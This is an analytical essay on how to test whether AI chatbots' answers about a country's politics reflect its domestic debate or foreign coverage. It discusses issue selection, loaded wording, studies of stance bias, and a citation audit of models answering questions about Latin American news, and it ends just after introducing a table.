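# Measuring whether AI models report a country's own political debates or foreign coverage of them

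## How a country's politics reaches a chatbot's answer

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions about politics by drawing on text that people wrote, much of it journalism. When the question concerns a dispute inside one country, such as India's 2019 citizenship law or the 2017 vote on Catalan independence, some of that text comes from the domestic debate, meaning the arguments that people and institutions in the country have with one another about its politics. Some comes from foreign coverage, meaning reporting and comment on the country by outlets based elsewhere. Either can be in any language. Researchers have begun to build tests intended to show which of the two an answer relies on.

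When a government pressures its own press, foreign outlets may print what domestic outlets cannot, so foreign coverage is not inherently the worse source. India ranks 157th of 180 countries in the press-freedom index cited in the Reuters Institute's *India*. But foreign correspondents write for readers abroad and choose the parts of a dispute that those readers will follow. If someone asks a chatbot what Indians are arguing about and the answer reflects London newspapers' coverage, they have no easy way to notice.

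The number of people who get news from chatbots is still modest. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of people call AI their main source. The institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, by the university's count. Weekly use was 17% among the youngest respondents, and most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. The institute's *Alarm bells are ringing in my brain* reports 22% for India, but that sample consists mainly of English-speaking internet users and does not represent the country.

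About a third of users want a chatbot to translate news into their preferred language, and about as many want it to compile stories from different outlets. Both uses can obscure where a story came from. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. That is a little under half of the users, and the rest mostly rely on the chatbot's answer.

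### Training text and retrieval

Reporting gets into an answer by two routes. One is training text, which a model learns from before anyone uses it. A developer gathers an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web, and trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts each next word well. Any one article changes those numbers only slightly, and no label is kept to show which outlet published it.

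The other route is retrieval, in which a system searches for documents and passes them to the model before it answers. The model uses those documents to write its answer, often with links, but it also draws on what it learned in training. A link beneath a sentence therefore does not prove that the sentence came from the linked page.

Publishers can already set separate rules for AI training and for use in AI answers. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) what to leave alone. The internet company Cloudflare has proposed extra lines for that file that state whether each use is allowed. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, a tally by a standards body for the news industry, lists 21 of 502 publishers as having adopted the lines. All 21 refuse training. Sweden's SVT Nyheter and the Dutch Nederlands Dagblad permit use in answers, while Norway's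 Dagbladet and The Atlantic refuse that too. If developers follow these rules, a chatbot can use an SVT report in an answer about Swedish politics even though no model was trained on it.

### Why either route might favour foreign coverage

Suspicions about training text usually start with how much of it is English. Developers seldom publish that share, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, tried to estimate it. They had several open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each generate 100,000 passages without a prompt, then ran a language detector on the results. English made up a far larger share of the output than of Common Crawl, a large public web archive in which about 40% of documents are in English. For Llama 2, an older Meta model whose developers disclosed the language mix, English made up about 90% of the training text.

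The method was checked on two sizes of Llama 2, where the estimated and disclosed language mixes had rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. These correlations show that the method puts languages in roughly the right order, but they are weaker evidence that its estimate of the English share is accurate.

Training a model on more text in a language seems to improve its knowledge of the place where people speak it. Takase and Honda found that most existing models improved on questions about Japanese culture after developers trained them further on Japanese. One version of Llama 3.1 went from 30.7 to 58.3 on one question set. The gains rose with the amount of computation spent on Japanese text specifically. Questions about culture differ from questions about party politics, but it would be odd if more text in a language made models know less about politics there.

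Developers also choose whether English dominates a model's training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an Indian system whose developers gave 44.8% of one training stage to twelve languages of the region, including 13.6% to Hindi, then cut the Indic share to 11.7% in a later stage.

These figures don't show where the text was written. English text about India might come from Delhi or from London. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) provides a little evidence on this, reporting that earlier audits of C4, a widely used collection of English web text, found it heavy with Wikipedia, patents and American news such as the New York Times. Governments also contribute text, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measures how much state media is in the web text used for training.

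When a chatbot searches the web, the tilt could come from the search step. A search engine may index and rank a large international site better than a small regional one, and chatbots tend to cite English sources even for news from places where people speak another language. Paywalls could tilt answers in either direction, since a chatbot may cite The Guardian, which is free to read, instead of a subscribers-only newspaper in Mumbai, or a free Indian website instead of a subscribers-only New York Times.

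Crawler blocking has the same ambiguity. The factsheet *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* reports that at the end of 2023, 79% of the most used news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 20% in both Mexico and Poland. For a question about Mexican politics, that pattern should favour the Mexican press, provided OpenAI obeys the sites' robots.txt files. More recently, BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* found that 79% of leading British and American news sites block crawlers that gather training text, and 71% block at least some that fetch pages for answers. India may be moving the same way. An executive at The Hindu, one of the country's big English-language dailies, told the Reuters Institute's panel that he backs blocking until AI companies pay.

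Blocking AI crawlers also changes the quality of the sources that remain available. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with only 9.1% of misinformation sites. So a system could draw entirely on a country's own websites and still rely on the less reputable ones.

### Language is not origin

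In the table, an outlet is domestic if its publisher is Indian and foreign if not. Someone has to look up each publisher, whereas software can easily detect a source's language. But treating Hindi sources as Indian and English ones as foreign would misclassify some outlets.

| | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic outlet** | Aaj Tak | Hindustan Times |
| **Foreign outlet** | BBC Hindi | The Guardian |

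A test that classifies news outlets only by language wrongly counts the Hindustan Times, an Indian newspaper published in English, as foreign and BBC Hindi, a British broadcaster's Hindi service, as Indian.

The errors can cancel out. An answer's domestic share is the proportion of the news outlets behind it that belong to the country asked about. If an answer cites one outlet from each cell, its domestic share is 50%, and a count of Hindi sources also gives 50%. If it cites Hindustan Times, The Hindu, the Times of India and The Guardian, its domestic share is 75%, but the language count gives 0%. If it relies on BBC Hindi alone, its domestic share is 0%, but the language count gives 100%.

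India also has a large English-language press. Media Cloud's *How the Indian News Covered the 2017 Farmer Protests* used a database of more than 650 English-language Indian news websites, from the Times of India to small blogs. Publishers who share a language can still report differently. In *No Permanent Friends or Enemies*, Han, Choi and Tan (2019) trained a model to identify the verbs that news articles use about pairs of countries. In English-language coverage of relations between the United States and China, Singaporean media leaned towards words like "strengthening" and "purchasing", and American media towards "criticizing" and "denouncing". This example concerns diplomacy rather than a domestic dispute, but counting sources by language would have grouped the two countries' coverage together.

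BBC Hindi is hard to classify by origin. India capped foreign ownership of digital news companies at 26% in 2020, while the British parent held 99% of BBC India. So four BBC employees left to found Collective Newsroom, a wholly Indian-owned company that would become the sole supplier of the BBC's Indian-language content, Newslaundry (2024) reported. Indian journalists at an Indian company now make BBC Hindi. But the BBC still commissions it and expects it to meet BBC editorial standards, according to the statement in AIB's *BBC staff launch new company to serve audiences* (2023), so it stays in the foreign row. A test that classified outlets by who employs the reporters would count it as Indian. Either rule is defensible, but a test has to state which one it uses, because BBC Hindi has the largest audience of any of the BBC's language services.

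### What differs between domestic and foreign coverage

Separating domestic from foreign outlets is useful only if their coverage differs. Journalism researchers have compared the two for decades, mostly by looking at frames. A frame is the choice of what an issue is about, who is responsible and what should be done. Stance, a separate property, is how far a text favours or opposes a position, government or policy.

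India's citizenship law shows the difference between a frame and a stance. The law opened a path to citizenship for non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries. When the bill was before parliament in 2019, the Indian news site ThePrint collected foreign headlines, including the BBC's "India's new 'anti-Muslim' law" and The Guardian's on a "citizenship bill excluding Muslims". Media friendly to the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) presented the same law as a refuge for persecuted minorities. Those frames come with opposite stances, but people can also share a stance and frame the law differently. Like the foreign critics, many protesters in the north-eastern state of Assam opposed the law, but they did so because it would let migrants from Bangladesh stay, Hindus included.

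*A Movement of Varying Faces* (Du, Zhu and Yang, 2018) compares newspaper coverage of Occupy Central, the 2014 street protests in Hong Kong against Beijing's rules for electing the city's leader. Two trained coders classified each story. The table gives the results for the Hong Kong daily Ming Pao and two foreign papers.

| Share of stories | Ming Pao (46 stories) | Financial Times (35) | New York Times (32) |
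|---|---|---|---|
| Cause lies inside Hong Kong | 87% | 11% | 16% |
| Cause lies outside, chiefly with Beijing | 4% | 77% | 69% |
| Beijing should solve it | 0% | 31% | 34% |
| Sources mainly from the movement | 33% | 34% | 75% |
| Mentions the 1989 Beijing protests | 0% | 37% | 28% |

The papers differed enormously over causes. Ming Pao mostly presented the events as a conflict among Hong Kong's own government and residents, while the foreign papers mostly attributed them to Beijing. Ming Pao's zero in the 1989 row is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues suggest that the comparison with 1989 gave context to readers who might not know much about China, and that Ming Pao's readers hardly needed it. Self-censorship, which they also raise as a growing concern in Hong Kong, would produce the same result.

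The study uses one newspaper per place, so the choice of paper matters. Hong Kong's press was split between pro-Beijing and anti-Beijing titles, and the study used Ming Pao, from the liberal or neutral middle. Anyone testing a chatbot faces the same choice when assembling a reference corpus, the collection of coverage they compare the model's answers with. An answer that blames Beijing looks like foreign coverage if Ming Pao is the domestic reference, but it might look local if the reference is an anti-Beijing paper.

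Spain's domestic press was split in its coverage of Catalonia's 2017 independence vote, which Spain's government considered illegal. In *Análisis del debate social y mediático durante el intento de referéndum*, Zamora-Medina and García-Jiménez (2022) coded 901 news items from the week that began with the vote on 1 October. They compared two Spanish national papers, two Catalan papers, The Guardian and the New York Times. Spanish aggression against Catalonia was the main action in 31% of the foreign papers' items, more than any other action, compared with 21% of the Catalan papers' items and 12% of the national papers'. Catalan aggression against Spain was the main action in 16% of the national papers' items and in one of the foreign papers' 64.

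On the question of who was attacking whom, then, the foreign papers stood closer to Barcelona than Madrid did. Calling their version "foreign" and the Madrid version "domestic" would be accurate about the publishers and misleading about the debate. (The Catalan figure is itself lopsided: 264 of its 278 items come from the conservative La Vanguardia and only 14 from the pro-independence Ara.)

The Indian evidence is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In *Northeast Delhi Riots of 2020*, Inukonda (2023) read 70 news items and social media posts about riots that killed 53 people during the unrest over the citizenship law. He argues that Western outlets reduced the violence to Hindu aggressors and Muslim victims. The essay is openly polemical and gives no counts, so it cannot show how common the pattern was. But he also observes that secular Indian media and the international press both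 treated the law as evidence of anti-Muslim policy, which is awkward for his side of the argument. A chatbot's answer could therefore sound like The Guardian but come from an Indian website.

The Hindi daily Dainik Jagran mostly backed the BJP's position in its reporting on the protests and the riots and gave the protesters little space, according to a study by the journalist Shireen Azam that Newsreel Asia's *Study* (2025) summarises. An answer based only on Dainik Jagran would have a domestic share of 100% but would leave out most of what the protesters had to say.

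## Choosing the questions

Foreign coverage can shape the questions used to test chatbots. A tester who lists India's political issues by reading London newspapers will include the citizenship law but miss any argument those papers never covered. A prompt that calls it "the anti-Muslim citizenship law" uses the critics' name for it. And if the model has to choose between "a refuge for persecuted minorities" and "discrimination against Muslims", it cannot express the view of the protesters in Assam, who opposed the law because it would let Hindu migrants stay.

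### An issue list drawn from the news

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, studied how a model's political answers vary with the language of the question and the model's country of origin. To choose issues, they collected 6,382 articles from seven American outlets, including CNN, Fox News and Politico, and 6,992 from a Chinese search platform that carries Xinhua, Guangming Daily and regional papers. Software grouped articles on similar subjects, GPT-4o summarised each group, and the researchers then picked 30 issues about China and 30 about the United States by hand.

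The prompts came from *IssueBench*, for which Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They kept the English ones that asked for help writing about politics and replaced the subject of each with a blank. That left 3,916 distinct templates with the users' spelling intact, such as "write me a poeem about", followed by the issue. Lim and Röttger translated 100 templates into Chinese. Using these templates in both languages, with neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of 60 issues, made 36,000 prompts. Lim and Röttger gave all of them to four models that are now fairly old: GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3 from the United States, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 from China.

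The stance scale runs from 1, for an answer that gives only the case in favour, to 5, for one that gives only the case against. A 3 means neutral or balanced, and refusals have their own label. A language model, called an LLM judge, scored the answers. To choose the judge, the researchers had people label 250 answers in English and 250 in Chinese. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 for English and 0.76 for Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of six candidate judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human labels, with a macro F1 of 0.813 (an accuracy score averaged over the six labels, where 1 is perfect).

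The judge did about equally well in English (0.809) and Chinese (0.802). This is reassuring, because a judge that made more errors in Chinese could create a language effect by itself. But its errors could still lean in opposite directions in the two languages.

The table combines the two favourable labels into one figure and the two unfavourable labels into another. The answer counts in the appendix suggest that these results cover only the neutral version of each issue.

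| Favourable / unfavourable answers | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% / 33% | 31% / 18% | 22% / 11% | 27% / 8% |
| Llama-3.3 | 12% / 40% | 22% / 33% | 21% / 18% | 24% / 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% / 34% | 38% / 15% | 14% / 19% | 17% / 30% |
| Qwen-3 | 13% / 27% | 39% / 11% | 13% / 19% | 14% / 30% |

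On China issues, all four models wrote more favourably in Chinese. On US issues, the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, became more critical in Chinese, while the totals for the two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama, became slightly more favourable. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States, but the claim about the United States fits the Chinese models better than the American models' totals.

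The totals are also hard to interpret because a favourable answer on a US issue does not necessarily favour the United States. For example, one of the 30 issues is "the strengthening of China-Russia in opposition to the U.S."

Lim and Röttger compared the two influences using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same mix of labels and 1 when they have no labels in common. The mean was 0.0663 for prompt language and 0.0559 for model origin, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). For comparison, GPT-4o-mini's shift on the China issues in the table comes to roughly 0.06.

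Whether language or model origin has the larger effect also depends on the issues, and a different 60 could easily have put origin ahead. Averaging the appendix's figures for single issues gives 0.11 for language and 0.08 for origin on the China list, but 0.04 for language and 0.06 for origin on the US list. These averages are higher than the headline ones, apparently because the appendix pools answers differently. Two issues, the treatment of Uyghurs and control over Tibet, account for more than a third of the origin effect on the China list.

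Origin is an imprecise label. Lim and Röttger say they cannot separate origin from differences in training data, and they present their findings about it as descriptive.

### Each list came from the other country's press

The search terms ("China" in the American outlets, "U.S." in the Chinese ones) and the captions of the issue tables show that the China issues came from American media and the US issues from Chinese media. Two sentences in the methods suggest instead that each country's press supplied its own issues, and most readers would probably guess the same from the abstract, which describes the issues as "sourced from national U.S. and Chinese news outlets".

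Domestic issues are a minority on both lists. The China list includes TikTok's ownership, the fentanyl trade, the Panama Canal, American reliance on Chinese medicines and Donald Trump's outreach to China before his second term. By a generous count, 11 of its 30 issues are about life or policy inside China, among them Tibet, the Uyghurs, censorship and the falling population, but house prices, pensions and schools are missing. The US list includes the diplomatic role of China's giant pandas, a summit between China, Japan and South Korea, and the release of China's own report on American human rights. About eight of its 30 issues are American domestic matters, such as gun violence, inflation and Boeing's safety failures, but abortion, immigration and health insurance don't appear.

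Most of the test's questions are not about the domestic debate in either country, so it provides little evidence of how models describe that debate. It can still be used to compare languages, because each issue appears in both. But the levels can't be compared across countries, because the two lists cover different issues. In English, GPT-4o-mini was unfavourable in 33% of its answers on China issues, which include cyber-espionage, and 11% on US issues, which include pandas.

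Drawing each country's issues from its own press would fix the American questions. The Chinese questions are harder to fix, because Xinhua is a state news agency and the government largely decides which issues it covers. A more informative design would use two lists of issues for each country, one from its own media and one from foreign media, and test the same models on both. Comparing the results would show how much the choice of list matters.

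### What to call the issue

In January 2023 Israel's justice minister, Yariv Levin, proposed to limit the Supreme Court's power to strike down laws, give the governing coalition control over the appointment of judges and weaken the government's legal advisers. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and the plan's supporters and opponents never agreed on what to call it.

Justice Minister Yariv Levin presented a package of "legal reforms" (Roznai and Cohen, *Populist Constitutionalism and the Judicial Overhaul in Israel*, 2023). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke of restoring "the correct balance between the branches of government" (JNS, *Netanyahu*). The opposition leaders Yair Lapid and Benny Gantz called the plan a "political coup" (The Jewish Independent, *Justice minister unveils sweeping proposals to shackle Israel's judicial system*). A group of Israeli political scientists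 called it a "regime coup" (editorial, *The crises of the Israeli democracy*, 2025). Israeli law professors who opposed it used "regime overhaul" (Law Professors' Forum, *The argumentative structures utilized by supporters of the regime overhaul*).

English-language outlets mostly chose between two milder terms. The Media Line's *Israel's Judiciary on Trial* explains that supporters call the plan the "judicial reform" and critics call it the "judicial overhaul". The New York Times' *The Social Rifts That Led to Israel's Judicial Crisis* (2023) uses "judicial overhaul", while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Israel's Judicial Reforms* uses "judicial reform". The Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom used both in *An explainer* (2023), with "judicial reform" in the headline and "the overhaul" in the line beneath it. The Associated Press wrote part of the article's text.

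Many Israelis also use the word "overhaul", so it doesn't prove that a source is foreign. But English coverage may leave out the harsher terms used in Israel. In its footnotes, Zulat's *Deri Law Harm to Rule of Law and Equality* (2023) cites an English headline from the Israeli daily Haaretz about a "Radical Judicial Overhaul" and a Hebrew one that it translates as "Regime Revolution". These are only weak evidence, because they come from different articles published two months apart.

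Each name makes a different question.

| Question to the model | Whose wording | What the question assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Should Israel adopt the judicial reform? | The government's | The courts need correcting |
| Should Israel adopt the judicial overhaul? | Critics' and much of the English-language press's | The change is sweeping |
| Should Israelis resist the regime coup? | Some opponents' | The plan is illegitimate and reaches beyond the courts |
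| Should the coalition hold a majority on the committee that selects judges? | Neither side's slogan | One part can stand for the whole plan |

A supporter of the plan, or a model trying to report what supporters think, can't answer the third question without first rejecting its wording. "Judicial revolution" would be even worse, because it has been used for opposite changes. *The crises of the Israeli democracy* introduces an article whose title applies the phrase to changes in the 1990s, when the court's powers grew, while Sachs (2023), in *Inside the Fight to Save Israeli Democracy*, uses it for the 2023 plan to cut those powers back.

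The fourth wording is probably the best for a test, though a tester would need several like it to cover the whole plan. Even a plain description can be worded in different ways. The Jewish Press (2023) reported that 61% of respondents to a January 2023 Direct Polls survey supported giving "Elected Officials and Public Representatives" a majority on the committee. In February, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Only a Minority of Israelis Support the Proposed Judicial Overhaul* reported that only 23% wanted to add politicians so that the coalition would have a permanent majority, while 63% preferred to keep the existing rule that politicians and justices must agree. The pollsters and dates differ, but the wording probably explains some of the 38-point gap between the 61% and the 23%. An article in The Jewish Press (2023) complained of an "implied threat" in how the institute described its results.

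The wording of a prompt can change which side a model takes. In IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues found that most of GPT-4o-mini's answers were favourable on 167 of 212 issues when the prompts asked it to write about the issue "being good", and most were unfavourable on 197 when the prompts said "being bad". Those prompts practically tell the model to take a side, so a loaded name for an issue should have a weaker effect, but IssueBench doesn't measure how much weaker.

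### Which answers the question allows

A question can name an issue well and still offer the wrong answer options. The Israel Democracy Institute asked whether parliament should be able to override the Supreme Court with 61 votes, and added in brackets that every coalition has that majority anyway. Among all respondents, 24.5% said yes and 44.9% said no. Another 22.9% would accept an override only with a significantly larger majority, a view that a yes-or-no question would have missed.

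Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models which side is justified in the Kashmir dispute "between India and Pakistan". Eight sided with India, though seven of those eight switched sides on at least one paraphrase of the question. The question leaves out Kashmiri independence, which people in Kashmir still argue for.

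They also reversed their questions to catch models that say yes to whatever the user asks. That works for "Was Russia justified?" and "Was Russia unjustified?" But they paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?", and anyone who favours two states would answer yes to both. Scoring those answers as opposite stances would wrongly mark a common position as inconsistent.

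### Drawing issues from the domestic debate

Party manifestos would have been a poor guide to Israel's domestic debates in 2023, even though parties write them for their own voters. The plan for judicial reform received "minimal attention" in the election campaign, according to *The crises of the Israeli democracy*. An opinion piece in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah describes a Religious Zionist Party platform whose official title included the words "Strengthen Israeli Democracy", and which many in the media renamed "The Plan to Destroy Democracy and Save Netanyahu". After the election, the coalition agreements put judicial reform ahead of everything else, as Roznai and Cohen recount. But the government's annual plan for 2023 didn't set it out in detail, Breuer reported in *Judicial reform not laid out in Israeli gov't's 2023 plan*, so a tester relying on official documents could still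 have missed the biggest argument of the year.

Parliamentary records would have included the debate by 11 January, when Levin submitted a draft bill. They also preserve each side's arguments in its own words. But the governing majority largely controls the agenda, and people without a seat enter the record only when a member speaks for them, so even a movement that holds large protests every Saturday can be nearly absent.

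Surveys that ask people to name the country's most important problem can pick up issues that politicians ignore. But the answers are usually labels such as "crime", which don't show what the sides are, and a national ranking can hide a minority's concerns. The Israel Democracy Institute asked a related question, about what people feared if the judicial changes passed. The rights of Israeli Arabs came ninth of ten worries in the full sample but first among Arab respondents, 87% of whom were worried. In another of the institute's surveys, most Arab citizens opposed the plan, and the institute suggested that they may have stayed away from the protests partly because violence and crime were more urgent to them. A list of issues drawn from the protests would miss their concern about violence and crime.

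Local search queries are cheap to collect and current, and they preserve the words people use. But people search for what they want to find out, which isn't always what they argue about, and a search for a minister's name reveals no opinion of the minister. People who are offline leave no queries. The messages behind IssueBench have similar gaps. Röttger and colleagues kept only English messages, and their software grouped messages into an issue only where at least 15 resembled one another, so a dispute in a small country could easily be left out. They acknowledge that they did not aim to represent any one political context in full. Sampling news events, as an audit of chatbots in Latin America does, can miss a long-running dispute that produces no event in the period sampled.

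Voting-advice questionnaires, which match voters with parties, provide both issues and positions on them. Röttger and colleagues used one, iSideWith, to compare models with American voters, and found the models closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of 20 issues. Only those 20 of their 212 issues had a counterpart on the site, and its visitors had to answer yes or no. A question on which all the parties agree is also of little use in such a questionnaire, even if their voters don't agree.

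The remaining option is to ask residents to write the questions. They are the most likely to know which disputes are current and which names imply taking a side. But the easiest residents to recruit are educated, urban and online, and a group from one political camp will write questions that reflect that camp's concerns. Residents may also choose international disputes over domestic ones. Alali and colleagues, who work at Qatar University, chose their own 24 issues, and about half are disputes between states or peoples, such as those over the Aegean islands and Crimea. The treatment of migrant workers in the Gulf is one of the few issues on their list that residents of a single country might argue about among themselves.

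A sensible tester would combine these sources. Parliamentary records could supply the bills, a survey with enough minority respondents could supply the issues parliament neglects, and residents from opposing camps could each strike out wording they find unfair.

### Translated questionnaires and the case for common questions

Many early tests skipped all this and gave models a ready-made questionnaire, often the Political Compass. This website quiz places people on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Translating it into Hebrew doesn't change the issues or the axes.

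The Political Compass fits Israel badly. Roznai and Cohen argue that fear about national security drives Israeli populism more than the economic and cultural tensions that drive it elsewhere. *The crises of the Israeli democracy* summarises the work of other scholars, who would replace the left–right axis with one between the democratic and Jewish elements of the state's identity. The Political Compass has no axis for security or for the state's identity, so two Israeli parties could get the same scores and still disagree about most of what Israelis argue over.

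Multiple-choice answers are a doubtful guide, since Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often took one stance in a multiple-choice test and another in free writing. Government human rights reports, another ready-made source, have their own slant, and Lim and Röttger criticise two earlier studies for taking prompts from them. The United States and China publish such reports about each other, so questions about one country can reflect the other's view of it, as in Lim and Röttger's own lists.

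Defenders of common questionnaires reply that countries cannot be compared without common questions. If a model does worse on India than on Israel, and the Indian questions were about citizenship and the Israeli ones about courts, the Indian questions may just have been harder. I think the defenders are right about comparisons of stance, because nobody can tell whether a model is more favourable to abortion in Polish than in Spanish without asking about abortion in both languages.

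To compare how well answers reflect each country's own debate, testers need to choose issues by the same rule, use the same number of issues, and score each answer against that country's debate in the same way. Identical wording can make the results less comparable. Asking about "judicial reform" in Israel in 2023 meant using one side's term, but the same question might be a dry administrative one elsewhere.

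Questions may still differ in difficulty between countries, because a dispute that the world's press has covered heavily is probably easier for a model than one the press has ignored. Testers could add a few shared issues to every country's list and report those results separately. If a model did as well on India as on Israel for the shared issues and worse only on the local ones, thin coverage of Indian disputes would be a plausible explanation, though the local questions might be harder for some other reason.

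## Counting the sources an answer cites

A tester can put the questions to a chatbot, collect the links it cites and count how many lead to outlets from the country in question. This citation audit doesn't require access to training text or a judgement about whether an answer is fair. But the tester has to decide what counts as a source and which country it belongs to, and both decisions can change the result.

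Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) audited four language models and three search engines in this way in *Web search in Latin America*. The audit covered 1,901 events in nine countries and took 49,207 requests. It was published in November 2026, but its events and models date from 2025.

### From an event to a list of outlets

The events came from GDELT, a database that collects news coverage from around the world and groups it by event. Kerche and colleagues chose the nine Latin American countries that GDELT mentions most: Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti. For each country they took the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned events between 29 April and 29 May 2025, leaving out any with fewer than five mentions. The models were trained on older text, so they would usually have to search for these events. Kerche then read the headlines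 and removed events that didn't belong to the country, cutting the list from 3,600 to 1,901.

Many of these events are still not domestic disputes. Of the 1,901 events, 771 involve more than one country. One sample question, filed under Brazil, asks when an American-Israeli hostage will be released. Another, filed under Mexico, asks about a Kentucky Derby event in the Quad Cities, which are in Iowa and Illinois. If questions like these passed the hand check, a low share of domestic sources is the right result for them.

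GPT-4o mini turned each headline into a question and translated it into Portuguese for Brazil, French for Haiti and Spanish elsewhere. Kerche checked 200 questions and found that 93% were clear without the headline. Of another 100, 97% were well translated. But the questions keep the headline's point of view. One was who pushed for the release of a "wrongfully detained veteran in Venezuela, according to his family". The veteran is American, and the first six sources for Grok's answer were Fox News, NBC News, the New York Times, the Associated Press, the Washington Post and India's Economic Times.

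Kerche and colleagues then varied the prompt language and the user's location separately, which gave them four types of user.

| | Asks in the local language | Asks in English |
|---|---|---|
| **In the event's country** | Local | Tourist |
| **In the United States** | Diaspora | Foreigner |

An audit that compares only locals with foreigners cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of place. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) uses a similar design to separate language from platform, running matched queries on Baidu in Chinese and on Google in Chinese and English. In the Latin American audit, the "local" user in Haiti writes in French, although far more Haitians speak Creole.

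Kerche and colleagues then collected the links. For the search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo), they kept the first ten results. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar, they kept every page the system retrieved, including those the answer didn't cite. For GPT-4o mini, they used only the cited pages because OpenAI's system didn't provide a list of the pages it retrieved. This makes comparisons between GPT-4o mini and the other three models somewhat less reliable.

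The count excluded encyclopedias, government pages and other non-news sites, which left about 215,000 of the 402,000 links. GPT-4o mini classified each site from the text of its landing page, and its labels matched Cloudflare's on 89% of 250 test sites.

Each site was assigned a country based on the ending of its address, such as .br for Brazil. Sites with endings like .com were assigned the country where the address was registered or, if that failed, the country that sent them the most visitors. The 500 most frequent news sites, which account for 84.3% of the news sources, were classified by hand, so the automatic rules matter mainly for small outlets.

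The rules may work worst for small outlets. A Venezuelan news site whose exiled editors registered it in Miami would count as American unless it was among the 500. The method also assigns one country to each web domain, so the Mexican edition of Spain's El País would count as Spanish even if Mexican reporters wrote all of it, just as BBC Hindi counts as British.

### Two scores

The first score is the domestic share. Write $S_i$ for the set of news outlets behind answer $i$, $S_i^{\text{dom}}$ for the domestic ones among them, and $n$ for the number of answers with at least one news outlet. Then

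$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_i^{\text{dom}}|}{|S_i|}$$

The measure is the share of cited outlets that are domestic, calculated for each answer and then averaged across answers. This gives every answer the same weight, however many links it has. Suppose one answer cites a single domestic outlet and another cites ten outlets, one of which is domestic. The average is 55%, but pooling all eleven citations would give 18%.

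The second score measures how often a system returns to the same outlets. It starts from a concentration figure:

$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i|\times|S_j|}$$

If we pick two different answers at random, then one outlet at random from each, $C$ is the chance that the two outlets are the same. Its inverse, $N = 1/C$, is the effective number of outlets. If $N$ is 100, the answers overlap about as much as if the system had drawn its sources evenly from 100 outlets.

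If three answers cite {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B}, and only B is domestic, their domestic shares are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so the mean share $D$ is 1/3. Picking one outlet at random from each of the first two answers gives the same outlet with probability 1/4, because only one of the four combinations (A with A) matches. The probability is 1/2 for the first and third answers and 1/4 for the second and third. The average is 1/3, so the effective number of outlets is its reciprocal, 3.

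A system that cited the same two Brazilian newspapers in every answer about Brazil would have a domestic share of 100% but an effective number of 2, so neither score is much use alone. The effective number also has to be calculated from many answers, because three answers with no outlet in common would make $C$ zero and $N$ infinite.

Both scores exclude answers that cite no news outlet. Search was optional for Claude and Grok, so the scores don't cover questions they answered without searching.

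### What the Latin American audit found

For local users, domestic sources made up an average of 41.3% of the search engines' results. The language models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower, or roughly 30% to 38%. The table gives each model's difference from the average search engine in percentage points, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
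|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6* | +1.5 | +5.9* | +3.4* |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2* | −4.1* | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Grok 3 | −9.5* | +2.1* | −7.6* | −2.3* |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6* | −1.5* | −3.7* | +1.8* |

Local users are the only group for whom all four models returned less domestic news than the search engines did. For other users, the direction of the difference varied by model, and GPT-4o mini returned more domestic news than the search engines to people asking in English.

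The local and diaspora columns differ only in where the user is. When a user asking in the local language moves from the United States to the event's country, Grok goes from 2.1 points above the search engines to 9.5 below. This change could come from Grok, the search engines, or both. A plausible explanation is that search engines return more domestic outlets when the user is in the country, while the models adjust less to location. Kerche and colleagues note that Perplexity doesn't seem to adjust at all. If this explanation is right, much of the local gap comes from search engines serving local users well.

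The differences between countries are larger than those between systems. Domestic news averaged more than half of the outlets across the search engines and models only in Brazil and Argentina. The domestic share broadly followed the number of web addresses registered under each country's own domain ending, which Kerche and colleagues take as a sign of the country's online presence. This comparison carries some risk of circularity because they also used that ending as their first test of whether an outlet was domestic, though the hand-checked 500 should limit it.

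The results for diversity depend heavily on the user. These are the effective numbers of outlets for questions about a single country.

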